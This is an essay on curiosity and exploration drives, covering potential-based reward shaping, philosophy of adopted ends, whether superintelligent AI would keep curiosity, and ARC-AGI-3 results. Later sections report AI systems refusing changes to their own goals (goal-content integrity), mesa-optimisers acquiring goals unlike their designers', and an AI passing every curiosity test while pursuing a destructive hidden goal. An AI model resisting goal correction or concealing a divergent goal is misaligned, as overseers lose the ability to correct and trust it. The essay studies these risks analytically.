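The shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell leave the best policy unchanged without the agent having to know how good that policy is. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole game these rewards cancel in pairs, leaving only the potentials at the start and the end. If the final potential is always 0, the total does not depend on what the agent did, so it cannot change which policy is best.

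In the box game, with no discounting, the potential might be 0 at the start, 1.2 after one clue, 2.4 after both and 0 when the game is over. Each clue then adds 1.2, as it did with the ordinary bonus, but an agent that has bought both loses 2.4 when it opens a box or walks away. This keeps a far-sighted agent from buying clues just for the bonus. At p = 0.2, even a two-step planner would buy both clues with the ordinary bonus, expecting an internal reward of 1.2. With the shaping reward, it expects −1.2 from buying them and walks away instead.

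But the shaping reward does not help the one-step planner, the agent that needed help. Even at p = 0.9, that planner expects to receive 1.2 for the first clue and to give it back on walking away, so the clue still looks like a loss of 1. It would buy the clue only if its calculation stopped before it returned the 1.2. The potential would then serve as an estimate of the position's value, and the planner would choose badly if that estimate were wrong.

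Most curiosity bonuses do not have this form, because they depend on the agent's whole history and change as it learns. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to convert them. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the method subtracts all the bonuses the agent has collected in an episode at the episode's last step. In two small test worlds, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up learning.

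The conversion requires a task divided into episodes with a definite end, and an animal's life has no such end early enough for the animal to learn from it. In a long episode, the deduction also comes many steps after the behaviour that earned the bonus, and a short-sighted agent may not connect the two. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a longer version of the work, guarantees that an agent cannot exploit the converted bonus once it has converged to an optimal policy. An agent that is still learning may chase bonuses that will later be deducted, and it can fall off the cliff while doing so.

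## Firm policies and adopted ends as alternatives to drives

Natural selection and designers give agents drives, but a person can also notice that a drive would be useful to her. Suppose someone plays the box game many times, with the prize present in 90 per cent of games (p = 0.9). She thinks only one clue ahead, so she always walks away with 0, while friends who enjoy collecting clues average 1.6 a game. She can tell from their results that she would do better if she liked clues as much as they do.

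Philosophers have long asked whether someone in her position can come to value something for its own sake because valuing it would be useful, and whether she should. She could instead make it a rule to buy both clues without caring about them.

### Means that become part of the end

John Stuart Mill held that happiness is the only thing people ultimately desire, but he admitted that they also want virtue, money and music for their own sakes. He tried to reconcile the two claims in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). People first want money for what it buys. Over time they associate having it with happiness, until some want to have it more than to spend it. By then, in Mill's view, the means has become part of the end, and virtue can become part of a person's happiness in the same way.

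G. E. Moore attacked this argument in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore objected that money is neither, so if people desire it for its own sake, pleasure is not the only thing they desire.

*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983) separates the question of whether people value a thing as an end or as a means from the question of whether its goodness depends on anything else. Music might be good only if people enjoy it, and they could still value it as an end. This distinction saves part of Mill's position, because it allows something to become an end because people take an interest in it, but it doesn't support the claim that people desire only pleasure.

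Mill describes a change that people undergo through habit, without deciding to. The same process produces both the lover of virtue and the miser, so loving something that was useful at first may not stay useful.

### The paradox of hedonism

Henry Sidgwick gave a reason to want such a change in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), where he argued that people who aim too directly at their own pleasure get less of it. He called this the "Fundamental Paradox of Egoistic Hedonism". For example, a chess player who keeps checking whether she is enjoying the game will enjoy it less than one who is trying to win. Sidgwick still thought people could pursue pleasure sensibly, by putting it partly out of sight and aiming at other things.

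Sidgwick saw little practical difficulty in doing this. People too easily become absorbed in the means and forget their original goal, sometimes even sacrificing the goal. If they can forget it too much, they can presumably forget it as much as they need to. This inference is a little hasty, because absorption that comes easily may be hard to stop at the right point. Elsewhere in the book, Sidgwick himself argues that people who act on impulses towards things other than their own happiness will sometimes lose happiness by it, as when a man who has fasted too long eats more than he knows is good for him.

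The paradox gives a different reason for having drives than the box game does. The clue buyer doesn't look far enough ahead, and a second step of planning would fix that. The distracted chess player could foresee everything and still enjoy the game less, because paying attention to the aim spoils her enjoyment.

### Ends to live for

In *Some Mysteries of Love*, Harry Frankfurt (2000) argues that people need final ends, things they pursue for their own sake, whatever those things are. He thinks someone who wanted everything only as a means to something else would find all activity pointless and would be bored. He considers boredom a serious threat because, as it deepens, a person notices fewer differences and her attention fades, and at the limit her conscious life would stop. So final ends are useful because they give people something worthwhile to do, but they are useful only to someone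 who values them for their own sake.

An end's usefulness in this sense is separate from the value of achieving it. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, quotes Frankfurt's example of a person who could do a great deal of good merely by pressing a button. Frankfurt thinks a life devoted to that good would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that takes complex and varied work.

But Frankfurt thinks people cannot choose to love something because loving it would be useful. In his view, love does not result from reasoning, and a person can at most arrange conditions that might make her stop loving something. She can even love something she recognises as worthless or bad.

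Schmidtz is more hopeful about choice. His example is Kate, who as a teenager wants a career but has none in particular in mind. She settles on surgery, trains, and comes to care about surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her goal of finding a career a maieutic end, after the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving herself other ends. He sees a more general goal behind all such goals, which is to find something to live for.

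Schmidtz argues that surgery can be an end for Kate even though she chose it as a means to having a career, because her reasons for choosing an end can differ from her later reasons for pursuing it. He may have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a university job, but he could still want to write after he retires. Kate's teenage goal of having a career also disappears once she has one, so she cannot still be operating on patients in order to achieve it.

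Choosing this way is usually slow. A person spends time on an activity, gets better at it, and comes to care about it. Schmidtz suggests looking for ends that suit one's talents and are difficult enough to be absorbing. If no option stands out, he thinks it can be rational to pick one and hope to grow into it. The woman in the box game could do this by spending her evenings on detective puzzles until she likes clues.

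She would be taking a risk, since devotion can outlast its usefulness. When Kate's husband dies, her love for him no longer gives her someone to live for, but she can't simply replace it. Schmidtz also describes a chess grand master who is completely satisfied with chess, partly because he has lost the ability to care about anything else. His satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that he chose well, just as the clue collector's internal reward is poor evidence that she is making a profit.

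### Boredom as a signal

Elijah Millgram replied to Frankfurt that ends can themselves become boring. According to the account of this exchange in Knowt's *Notes on Doing Valuable Time*, a reader's summary, people may stay engaged because they can reset their ends. On this view, boredom and interest are evidence about which ends to keep. This evidence is most useful to someone who couldn't have known beforehand what would be worth pursuing. For example, a student may have to try surgery to find out whether it suits her.

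Elpidorou argues in *The bored mind is a guiding mind* that boredom has a similar function. It makes people aware that their situation is unsatisfactory and pushes them towards a new goal. A bounded agent could use such a signal without predicting anything, since it only has to react to how its present activity feels.

Boredom can be a misleading signal, however. *Boredom and the Divided Mind* points out that people avoid actions they know are best because those actions are boring, and do things they don't think are good because they are bored. A medical student who gave up whenever anatomy became dull would never find out whether she liked operating. Boredom also depends on how interesting an activity is, which may have little to do with how useful it is. A clue lover might not get bored if the prizes disappeared from the boxes but the clues stayed ingenious.

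### Policies and revisable attachments

A person can make it a rule to buy both clues without liking them. The philosopher Michael Bratman (not the Bratman who tested learned rewards in Othello) explained why such rules are reasonable in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have little time to deliberate and must coordinate what they do now with what they will do later, so they settle some matters in advance and leave the details open. Once someone has a plan, she stops considering options that conflict with it and thinks about how to carry it out. She can still reconsider the plan, but she doesn't do so at every step. Whether it was reasonable not to reconsider on a given day depends on whether her general habits about when to reconsider serve her well.

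Mill had made a related point about sailors, who rely on astronomy without doing the calculations at sea, because they carry an almanac of positions calculated in advance.

The gain from a firm policy depends on how much time and effort planning takes. Suppose that our player has learned to look two clues ahead, but that checking p and working out what to do takes time and effort worth 0.3 to her. If a share f of the games have p = 0.9 and the rest have p = 0.2, planning each game earns 1.6f − 0.3 on average, and always buying both clues earns 2.8f − 1.2. The policy is better if f is above 3/4. A liking for clues would earn as much as the policy, so she has no reason to prefer either based on average earnings.

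Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes a person who falls between the policy follower and the devoted lover. This person wants his life to do as much good as possible, but he helps his wife or friends because he cares about them, without calculating the benefits. He would try to change these attachments if he came to believe they did more harm than good.

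Bernard Williams had objected to consulting a principle before acting on love. In a case that Frankfurt discusses, a man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. Williams says that if the man stops to consider whether morality permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many". Railton's agent would jump in without considering this, since his concern with the general good affects which attachments he keeps and need not enter his mind in an emergency.

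*The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a book chapter, objects that an agent who keeps his ends only on condition that they maximise utility is never unconditionally committed to them, so they cannot be central to who he is. Railton can answer that an attachment can be deep even if the agent would change it under some conditions, since most people's love would not survive every discovery about the person they love. Kate's grief is harder for him to accommodate, since her devotion is deep partly because she can't withdraw it when it stops doing her good. The deeper an attachment is, the less likely the agent is to change it.

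### Rule worship

J. J. C. Smart argued in 1956 that it is mere "rule worship" to follow a useful rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good. He still accepted rules of thumb for people who have no time to calculate or who expect their calculations to be biased.

A policy can meet this charge if its holder treats knowing that it sometimes fails differently from knowing that it fails in the present case. The player knows that some games have no prize. If checking costs 0.3 and good games are common, she may sensibly buy the clues without checking. But if someone tells her for free that p is 0.2 in this game, she should not buy them.

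But her judgement that a case is an exception may be unreliable. Before she learned to look further ahead, the first clue seemed a waste of money in every game, so every game would have looked like an exception to the rule. A good policy therefore has to specify which reasons justify departing from it. It should allow an exception when she gets news that the prize is probably missing, but not when she just thinks that one clue won't change her decision.

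Smart's charge applies differently to someone who loves clues, because she follows no rule and buys the clue because she wants it. One can still ask why she cultivated a liking she knew would sometimes cost her money, and she can reply that she couldn't have had the liking only when it was useful. This defends her decision to acquire the liking, but not each purchase. Railton accepts a similar distinction. In one of his examples, a man makes an extra trip to see his unhappy wife, although giving the fare to charity would do more good. The trip may be wrong and still come from the character it is best for him to have. Even this defence fails for Mill's miser once his love of money makes his life worse overall.

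Sidgwick's hedonist has only partly set aside her aim of happiness, so she can return to it when a pursuit seems to be reducing happiness too much. If she returns to it too often, she will bring back the problem she was trying to avoid.

### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose a demon threatens to torture a man unless the man admires him. The man has good reason to want to admire the demon, and even to take a pill that would make him do so, but the threat doesn't make the demon admirable. Philosophers call the threat the wrong kind of reason for admiration. Similarly, the fact that people who like clues profit from liking them doesn't show that clues are worth having for their own sake.

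Herman (2007) finds the underlying distinction in Kant, for whom value is more than the fact that somebody values something. Mill's account of proof leads to a similar gap. According to Mill, people can prove that something is good only by showing that it is a means to something they already accept as good. By that method, the player can prove that liking clues is good as a means, but not that clues are good as ends.

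The objection does not apply to the policy, because an agent can follow it without believing that clues are valuable in themselves. The objection is also weak against a simple drive. A rat can like new corridors without judging them worth liking, and so without being mistaken about their worth.

Adopted ends are more vulnerable to the objection than firm policies are. Schmidtz can reply that usefulness was Kate's reason for taking up surgery, but that she now has other reasons to continue, such as the patients who depend on her. He claims only to show that choosing a final end can be rational, not that the end itself is, so he concedes much of what the objection demands. His answer works better for surgery than for clues, because surgery offers more to care about once a person is used to it.

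Frankfurt rejects the assumption behind the objection. He thinks that love gives its object value for the lover and isn't a response to value already there, so the lover has no earlier fact about worth to get wrong. On his view, though, the only ground for calling a love mistaken is that it conflicts with other things the person loves.

An adopted end may also be unstable for someone who remembers why she adopted it. *The Paradox of the End* suggests that an end may be valuable because it directs people's efforts, but only while they believe it matters. If the player keeps reminding herself that clues matter only because liking them is useful, she may never come to like them. She has to find something in the puzzles that interests her, and she can't be sure beforehand that she will.

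### Drive, policy and planning compared

| Approach | Foresight the agent needs | When the strategy stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | None, if selection or a designer chose the drive well | The agent continues until the liking fades or another motive outweighs it |
| Policy | Enough to choose it once, or a record of past results | The agent continues until something prompts a review |
| Case-by-case planning | Enough to see the benefit every time | The agent stops as soon as it can see that the benefit has gone |

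Adopting an end takes some foresight, as choosing a policy does, but once a person has grown into the end, it changes about as slowly as a drive.

Suppose the player faces 900 games with p = 0.9 and then 100 with p = 0.2, and that checking and planning a game still reduces her payoff by 0.3. If she plans every game, she gains 1,440 from the good games and loses 300 to planning, for a total of 1,140. If she has a permanent liking for clues, she gains the same 1,440 but loses 120 in the bad games, for a total of 1,320. If she follows a policy that she reviews before every twentieth game, she loses 15 to reviews and at most 23 in bad games before she notices the change, so her total is at least 1,402.

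The policy does so well because the games change only once. If good and bad games were mixed at random, she would learn only about the next game from a review, and planning each game would earn 0.5 at f = 1/2, compared with 0.2 for always buying. Reviews also work only if she checks the right thing. If she had never imagined that the prizes could disappear, she might review her spending on clues and never check whether the boxes were empty.

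A policy is also hard to keep, which the totals don't reflect. A player who can look only one clue ahead has to pay for a first clue that seems worthless to her because of her friends' results. People can do this, though they often break their resolutions. An animal that can't represent a rule or remember why it adopted one would need to like the clue in order to seek it.

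## Whether a far-sighted artificial agent would need or keep curiosity

If a drive to explore makes up for short foresight, a machine that planned much better than any person might not need that drive. Sorg and colleagues' conjecture about unbounded agents also suggests this. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that such a machine need not be curious. His post, *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, starts by comparing curiosity with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if a truck hits it. It might avoid trucks because it fears death, or it might work out that it can't deliver coffee if it is wrecked, and so reject any plan that involves walking in front of a truck.

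A machine with difficult goals has to notice surprises and investigate them until it can explain them. It can do this because explanations help it act, whether or not it likes surprises. Soares accepts that machines may have something like a drive to investigate, but denies that needing to investigate proves they have one.

### An allowance for lucky finds

The hardest case for this view is a discovery that nobody could have predicted. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, discuss one in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone notices an odd patch of ground, digs there out of curiosity, and finds buried treasure. A planner that tried to list the likely benefits before digging would probably have found none.

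Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people don't investigate things at random. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes them very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and waking up with a hand still attached to the wrist doesn't make them curious at all. These differences reflect what was worth investigating in the past. A machine could study the same history and learn that some information turns out to be useful for reasons nobody foresaw. It could then set aside some effort to look for such information, perhaps by investigating every squawk but digging up patches only when that takes little effort.

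Suppose an agent loses 1 point for digging up a patch, and one patch in 200 hides something worth 500 points. On average, digging gains 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 points. A planner that counts only the benefits it can name values the dig at −1 and won't dig, but a planner that adds 2.5 for unexpected finds will. If only one patch in 1,000 hides a find, the second planner should lower its allowance to 0.5 and stop digging, while an agent with a fixed liking for odd patches would keep digging and lose points on average.

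But the planner needs a source for the one-in-200 figure. An agent that digs up ten patches has about a 5 per cent chance of finding anything, so its own experience will usually suggest that digging is useless. Natural selection could draw on the results of many lives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human, to learn from records of human history and to need fewer examples than evolution did.

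They also doubt that human curiosity is a good standard. For a long time, people were satisfied to explain lightning as the work of an angry Thor. The mathematical explanation is far more useful, but it often bores students. A machine that estimated the value of information could pursue the useful explanation without having to find it interesting.

### Car doors, pawns and cheesecake

Yudkowsky and Soares compare adopting curiosity for the pleasure of satisfying it to taking a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to go somewhere, and the drug would not improve their driving or their shopping. It might even distract them from their trip by making them want to keep opening the door. A machine that didn't pursue pleasure would likewise have no reason to adopt curiosity because it is pleasant. If it did pursue pleasure and could alter itself, it might as well make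 itself feel good all the time, whether or not it discovered anything.

Their chess example is less convincing for agents with limited foresight. They argue that a player will probably do better by protecting pawns when this helps to win than by being attached to pawns. That is true of a player who can tell when protecting pawns helps. But a player who sees only a few moves ahead can benefit from being attached to them, much as Bratman and colleagues' Othello program benefited from a reward for having pieces on certain squares.

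The third example, about boredom, is a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants only to eat as much cheesecake as possible, weighted by tastiness. It can find out how tasty a recipe is only by trying it. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy on experiments, never making the same cake twice, until further improvements became negligible. It would then turn every other galaxy into the best cake it had found and eat that cake until the end of time.

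This follows from the same reasoning as the bandit problems. Experimenting with one more galaxy uses at most about a billionth of the eater's resources, so the eater should continue as long as it expects the experiments to improve the recipe by more than about one part in a billion. Because it has so much to gain from a better recipe, it explores extremely thoroughly without any liking for novelty. It then stops completely, because it doesn't dislike repetition. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) mentions a similar case, the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

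The cheesecake eater can safely stop exploring because the tastiness of a recipe never changes and nobody else is competing for the galaxies. It would have to keep exploring if tastiness changed or it had competitors.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely use a pure calculation of the value of information in place of curiosity, but they aren't certain. They concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. A system rewarded for random exploration early in its training might also develop instincts about what to investigate. They are more confident that these instincts would differ from human curiosity, which is only one of many ways to serve the same purpose.

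### Copied minds and shared experience

In a comment under Soares's post, Gwern Branwen gives a different reason to expect machines without curiosity or play. Branwen also published the comment separately as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. Each generation of cats starts almost from nothing, because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into a kitten and the cat genome is too small to hold everything an adult has learned. Kittens therefore have to practise skills such as pouncing.

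A kitten takes at least half a year to become a competent hunter, but a robot cat could start with skills that another robot had already learned. Its makers could copy the weights, the adjustable numbers of the neural network that hold those skills, into every new body. The copy would only need to adapt to small differences between bodies. Some robots already do this within seconds because their designers trained them on many slightly different simulated bodies. If copying skills were not enough, the robots could also exchange recordings of everything that had happened to them.

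Gwern also treats curiosity as useful only under certain conditions. The world must be unpredictable enough to leave something to learn, but not so unpredictable that learning is hopeless. The agent must be able to remember and use what it finds, and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of exploring. Machines that share experience can do without some of these conditions. No single machine has to live long enough to benefit from its discoveries, because the others will. They can also learn from human mistakes, including those in many years' worth of videos of people attempting foolish stunts.

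In a fleet of such machines, each might even act as if one theory of the world were certainly true until the machine succeeded or was destroyed, and the others would learn from the result. In the box game, a single player who draws a possible world at random and plans as if it were real in this way loses 3.5 a game on average. But suppose a thousand copies play in turn, with the prize in the same box for all of them, and each learns what the earlier ones found. At most three copies open a wrong box, for a total loss of 18, and every copy after that gains 4, which is more than the 2 that a single player earns by buying both clues.

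The benefit depends on the copies facing the same problem. If the prize is in a new place in every game, knowing where it was last time is useless, and each fanatic again loses 3.5 on average. Sharing also doesn't help much when a reward is very hard to reach by chance. Suppose every step offers four actions and only one leads onwards. An agent that acts at random will complete a ten-step route about once in a million attempts, and a large fleet could make that many. A twenty-step route would take about a trillion attempts.

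The argument that copying knowledge between robots reduces their need for curiosity and play is strongest for play as practice, because a new robot does not need to relearn what an earlier one knew. It is weaker for discovery, because copying cannot supply knowledge that none of the robots has, and identical robots are likely to overlook the same possibilities.

### How the agent becomes capable

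Another commenter under Soares's post accepted that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asked, "how do you get there?" A young or partly trained agent can't make such a plan, but a curiosity drive adds to its rewards and lets it improve its skills and its understanding of the world through free play. The commenter therefore expects powerful machines to have such drives unless their designers make some effort to leave them out.

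The experiments with simulated agents support the first part of this. Agents with no reward for exploring often failed to find the goal at all, so they couldn't learn how much to allow for it. Agent57's record on the Atari games shows that a program with built-in drives can at least become very good at what its designers built it for. Gwern nonetheless dismisses such programs, and cites Agent57 as an example of an approach that leads nowhere.

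In Gwern's account, machines become capable because training teaches them whatever raises their reward, so they will learn to explore if their tasks reward exploring. Language models also have a head start that the commenter's question leaves out, since they learn from text by people who have already explored a great deal. This reliance on other people's curiosity won't take them beyond what people have recorded.

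The second part of the commenter's claim doesn't follow as easily. Designers can remove an exploration bonus when training ends. By then, an agent might have learned that investigating surprises usually helps with its tasks, and keep investigating them only for that reason. Or training might have left it liking surprises. Both possibilities are consistent with the agent having needed the bonus to become capable.

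### Rivals as capable as the agent

Soares's argument is about agents that can foresee much of what their exploring will bring, and such agents may never exist. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Faster computers might not close the gap, because they give an agent more to model by letting it observe the world in finer detail and letting other people build more complex agents.

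Suppose two rivals have equal computing power, and each would need all of it to simulate the other in full. Neither could run that simulation and still have computing power left to choose its own actions. If both double their power, each also becomes twice as hard to simulate, so neither gains any foresight about the other. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of limit as general, describing a setting in which an agent is constrained, whatever its capacity, because it is part of the environment.

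An opposing view draws on the "platonic representation hypothesis", which says that AI models converge on the same picture of reality as they grow. If so, a simulator that learned from enough data might approach the process that generates real events, and agents trained in it would do well in the real world straight away. But an agent can know exactly how its world works and still be unable to predict its rivals, just as two chess players who know all the rules can't be sure of each other's moves.

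Rivals therefore make it doubtful that any agent can stop exploring for good, as the cheesecake eater does, but they don't show that the agent needs a drive to explore. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent that allows properly for its own errors gains nothing from a fixed liking. A short-sighted agent that knows roughly how short-sighted it is can correct for this with an allowance that it revises as it learns. A fixed liking is better only if working out the allowance takes more time or computation than it saves, or if the agent misjudges its own errors.

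Rivals can also exploit a drive. If an agent always investigates strange squawks, an enemy can play it recordings of them. An agent with a learned allowance would also be fooled at first, but it could lower the allowance after a few false alarms. Bostrom points out that the usual proof that information never has negative value assumes other agents can't see inside the agent. An agent whose rivals can see what it knows, or what it wants to know, may do better to stay ignorant.

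### Goals that are cheap to compute

Training might lead a capable agent to value curiosity as an end even if it doesn't need to. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) discusses mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for plans to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the one the designers train for.

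Computing time is one reason training may favour a system with a simpler goal than the designers' objective. Suppose a system that models the objective in full scores 100, while one with a simpler goal scores 90. Training would favour the first. But if training also penalises computing time, and the first system loses 30 points for this while the second loses 5, the second scores higher, by 85 to 70. Such a penalty may make mesa-optimisers less likely to arise, but those that do arise are more likely to have the wrong goal.

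Training may also give an agent a goal other than its designers' objective because that goal is simpler to describe. Goals that merely do well in training greatly outnumber goals that match the objective, so some of them will probably be simpler than any that match. Hubinger and colleagues give food and pain as examples of things an agent can represent briefly, because they are closely related to its sensory input. Samuelson and Swinkels give a similar reason why a taste for carrots evolves more easily than knowledge of vitamin A.

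Surprise also seems to be a goal that takes little computation, because an agent that already predicts its next observation only has to compare the prediction with what it sees. If the training tasks reward finding things out, training could therefore produce an agent that likes surprise instead of one that calculates what each discovery is worth. The internal reward that Sorg and colleagues' search chose for the forgetful bird is some evidence that this can happen, but the experimenters had included a reward for neglected actions among the candidates. The argument about mesa-optimisers is also theoretical. It concerns what training would tend to favour, and it gives no reason to expect curiosity rather than another simple goal that might do well. Measurements on existing models are better evidence of what training produces.

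A machine that acquired curiosity might not be curious in a way people would welcome. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, a reply to Elon Musk's idea of making AI safe by making it curious. If designers reward a machine whenever it acts curious, it might end up finding lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. But its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on the atoms that interest people. A machine with this goal would pass every test of curiosity the designers had set. If it became powerful enough, it might prefer to destroy the solar system, because there would then be no atoms left to locate.

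Some people hope that a curious machine would keep humans around because it would find them interesting. Soares replies that the machine could satisfy its curiosity more efficiently in other ways.

### Whether an agent would remove its own curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI which started with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a calculation, given the chance. The drive would sometimes lead the AI to waste resources on things like useless puzzles, leaving fewer for whatever else it wanted.

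Another of their examples seems to support the opposite conclusion. They imagine a machine whose only goal is to fill the universe with small titanium cubes. It refuses to change itself to want happiness, even though it would be glad of the change afterwards, because it judges the change by its current goal and there would be fewer cubes. Bostrom calls this reason for preserving one's goals "goal-content integrity". By the same reasoning, a machine that valued discovery as an end should refuse to delete its interest in discovery.

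Suppose a machine values one cube and one discovery equally, and expects to make 100 cubes and 20 discoveries, for a total of 120. If it deleted its interest in discovery, it would make 110 cubes and only the 5 discoveries that help with making cubes. Afterwards it would count only cubes and judge the change an improvement. But by its present standard, the change lowers the total to 115, so it keeps its interest in discovery. It would still be willing to improve its methods. If its curiosity leads it to investigate puzzles that turn out to be repetitive, it could find a better way to choose what to investigate, and perhaps make 105 cubes and 20 discoveries.

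The two examples are compatible if the drive in the first is only a habit or method of the machine's, rather than one of its ends. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the drive is separate from whatever makes a mind approve of having it. They add in a footnote that the pressure towards efficiency applies only to AIs that don't already prefer to seek information in an emotional way. People also differ in whether they approve of their own drives. Someone who can't stop checking the news might gladly take a pill to end the urge, but an astronomer would probably refuse one that ended her interest in the stars.

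Whether a machine would discard its curiosity depends on how training had built the curiosity in. The machine would also need to be able to inspect and edit its own goals reliably. If it couldn't, it might keep a drive it would rather be without, as people do.

Bostrom lists some situations in which an agent would change even its final goals. It may have goals about what its goals should be, such as wanting to become compassionate. Other agents may be able to read its goals and refuse to deal with it unless it changes them. Or part of its goals may affect decisions too seldom to be worth the resources needed to store and apply it. A curious agent surrounded by rivals could face the last two situations. Partners might not trust a machine liable to abandon a shared project for something more interesting, so it might give up its curiosity to gain their trust.

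### Whether competition would eliminate play

Some machines or people might keep valuing curiosity and play for their own sake, while others might do the same work without them. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asks what would happen if the two groups had to compete.

He argues that much of the meaning in human life comes from activities people enjoy for their own sake, such as games, humour, love, art and scientific discovery. People inherited their taste for these things from ancestors to whom it was useful, or at least not too harmful, but it might not be useful in future. Human drives are already badly matched to modern conditions. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men want to do this.

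Bostrom imagines a future in which technology can copy human minds into computers, where they can reproduce almost instantly. Natural selection among them could be very fast, and it might favor constant, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He calls agents that stay conscious and interested in play eudaemonic, from the Greek word for flourishing. In this scenario, agents that never play outcompete them.

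Being outcompeted could mean extinction or a shrinking share of the world's resources. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One spends a tenth of its income on play and grows by 4.5 per cent a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent. After 100 years, the players still own about 38 per cent of the total. After 1,000 years, they own less than 1 per cent, although they are far richer than when they started. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because the other group would have used up resources that the players could have put to better use.

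One reply he considers is that play might survive as a display, since animals and people often do apparently useless things to show how fit or rich they are, as a peacock does with its tail. But many such displays serve to attract mates, which copied minds would not need. Copied minds could also prove their qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them. And some displays are worthless in themselves, such as the public destruction of property in certain chiefs' contests for prestige.

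The players might also survive by making alliances. Unlike plants and animals, future minds may be able to prove that they have permanently committed to an alliance. In a war over resources, some players could join the winning side in return for lasting protection. Bostrom thinks this is possible but a wasteful and dangerous way to reach a settlement.

Secure property rights would prevent the others from robbing the players but wouldn't protect resources that nobody owns yet, such as distant galaxies. The faster-growing group would reach most of those first. Some players might also change their minds, or have descendants who didn't care for play. And if everyone would like play to survive but each person's contribution makes almost no difference, too few people will contribute.

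Bostrom therefore favours taxes and subsidies. In the example, a tax that took a tenth of the second group's growth would bring it down to 4.5 per cent and keep the shares equal. But a country that imposed such a tax would fall behind countries that didn't. He concludes that only a singleton could make the policy last. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government, a very powerful machine, or even a shared moral code with a means of enforcement.

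All of this assumes that agents that value play and discovery are less efficient. If the world is too complicated for any agent to plan all its exploration, agents that like discovery might compete equally well or even do better, at least when it leads them to useful things. This reply supports curiosity more than play, and it defends each only to the extent that it is useful, so competition would still work against an astronomer who studies stars that will never matter to anyone.

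The scenario also needs competitors. If one machine came to control everything, as the cheesecake eater does, nothing would select for or against its curiosity. Any future play or discovery would then depend on the goals the machine had acquired in training and on what it allowed other beings to do.

Bostrom wants to undermine confidence that evolution will continue in a good direction by itself. He doesn't claim that the bleak outcome is likely, and he thinks the evidence supports no firm view either way. He also admits that a singleton could turn out to be a permanent and oppressive global regime.

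## What current AI systems show about curiosity and exploration

Researchers can see how well current AI systems explore by giving them games without instructions. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and contests for AI, released a set of 135 such games called ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, working out how a game behaves, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it.

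The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one game in which the player has to discover that a certain object changes the shape of a key, and that the right shape opens the exit. The second level adds pellets that give the player more moves, and the third adds colours to the key.

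### How the games score exploration

For each level that an agent finishes, the basic score is

score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of moves the agent made, and h is roughly the median number of moves among people who finished the level on their first attempt. If h is 10 and a is 100, the agent scores 1 per cent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an agent that takes twice the human number of moves keeps only a quarter of the credit, and concludes that the formula strongly favours planning over trial and error.

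Suppose a level takes 10 moves once the player understands it, and a typical person makes 10 exploratory moves first. An agent that also takes 20 moves in total scores 100 per cent. An agent that makes 20 more exploratory moves takes 40 in total and scores 25 per cent. But an agent that doesn't experiment at all may never find out how to win, and so score 0.

Only moves that affect the game count toward the score, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. It should therefore keep thinking whenever that might save a move. Animals and robots can seldom think without some penalty for the delay.

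### From under 1 per cent to 62.7

In March 2026, no leading model scored 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation was then comparing models with the second-best of ten people. The April version of its paper compares them with a more typical person and gives the best score at launch as 0.50 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

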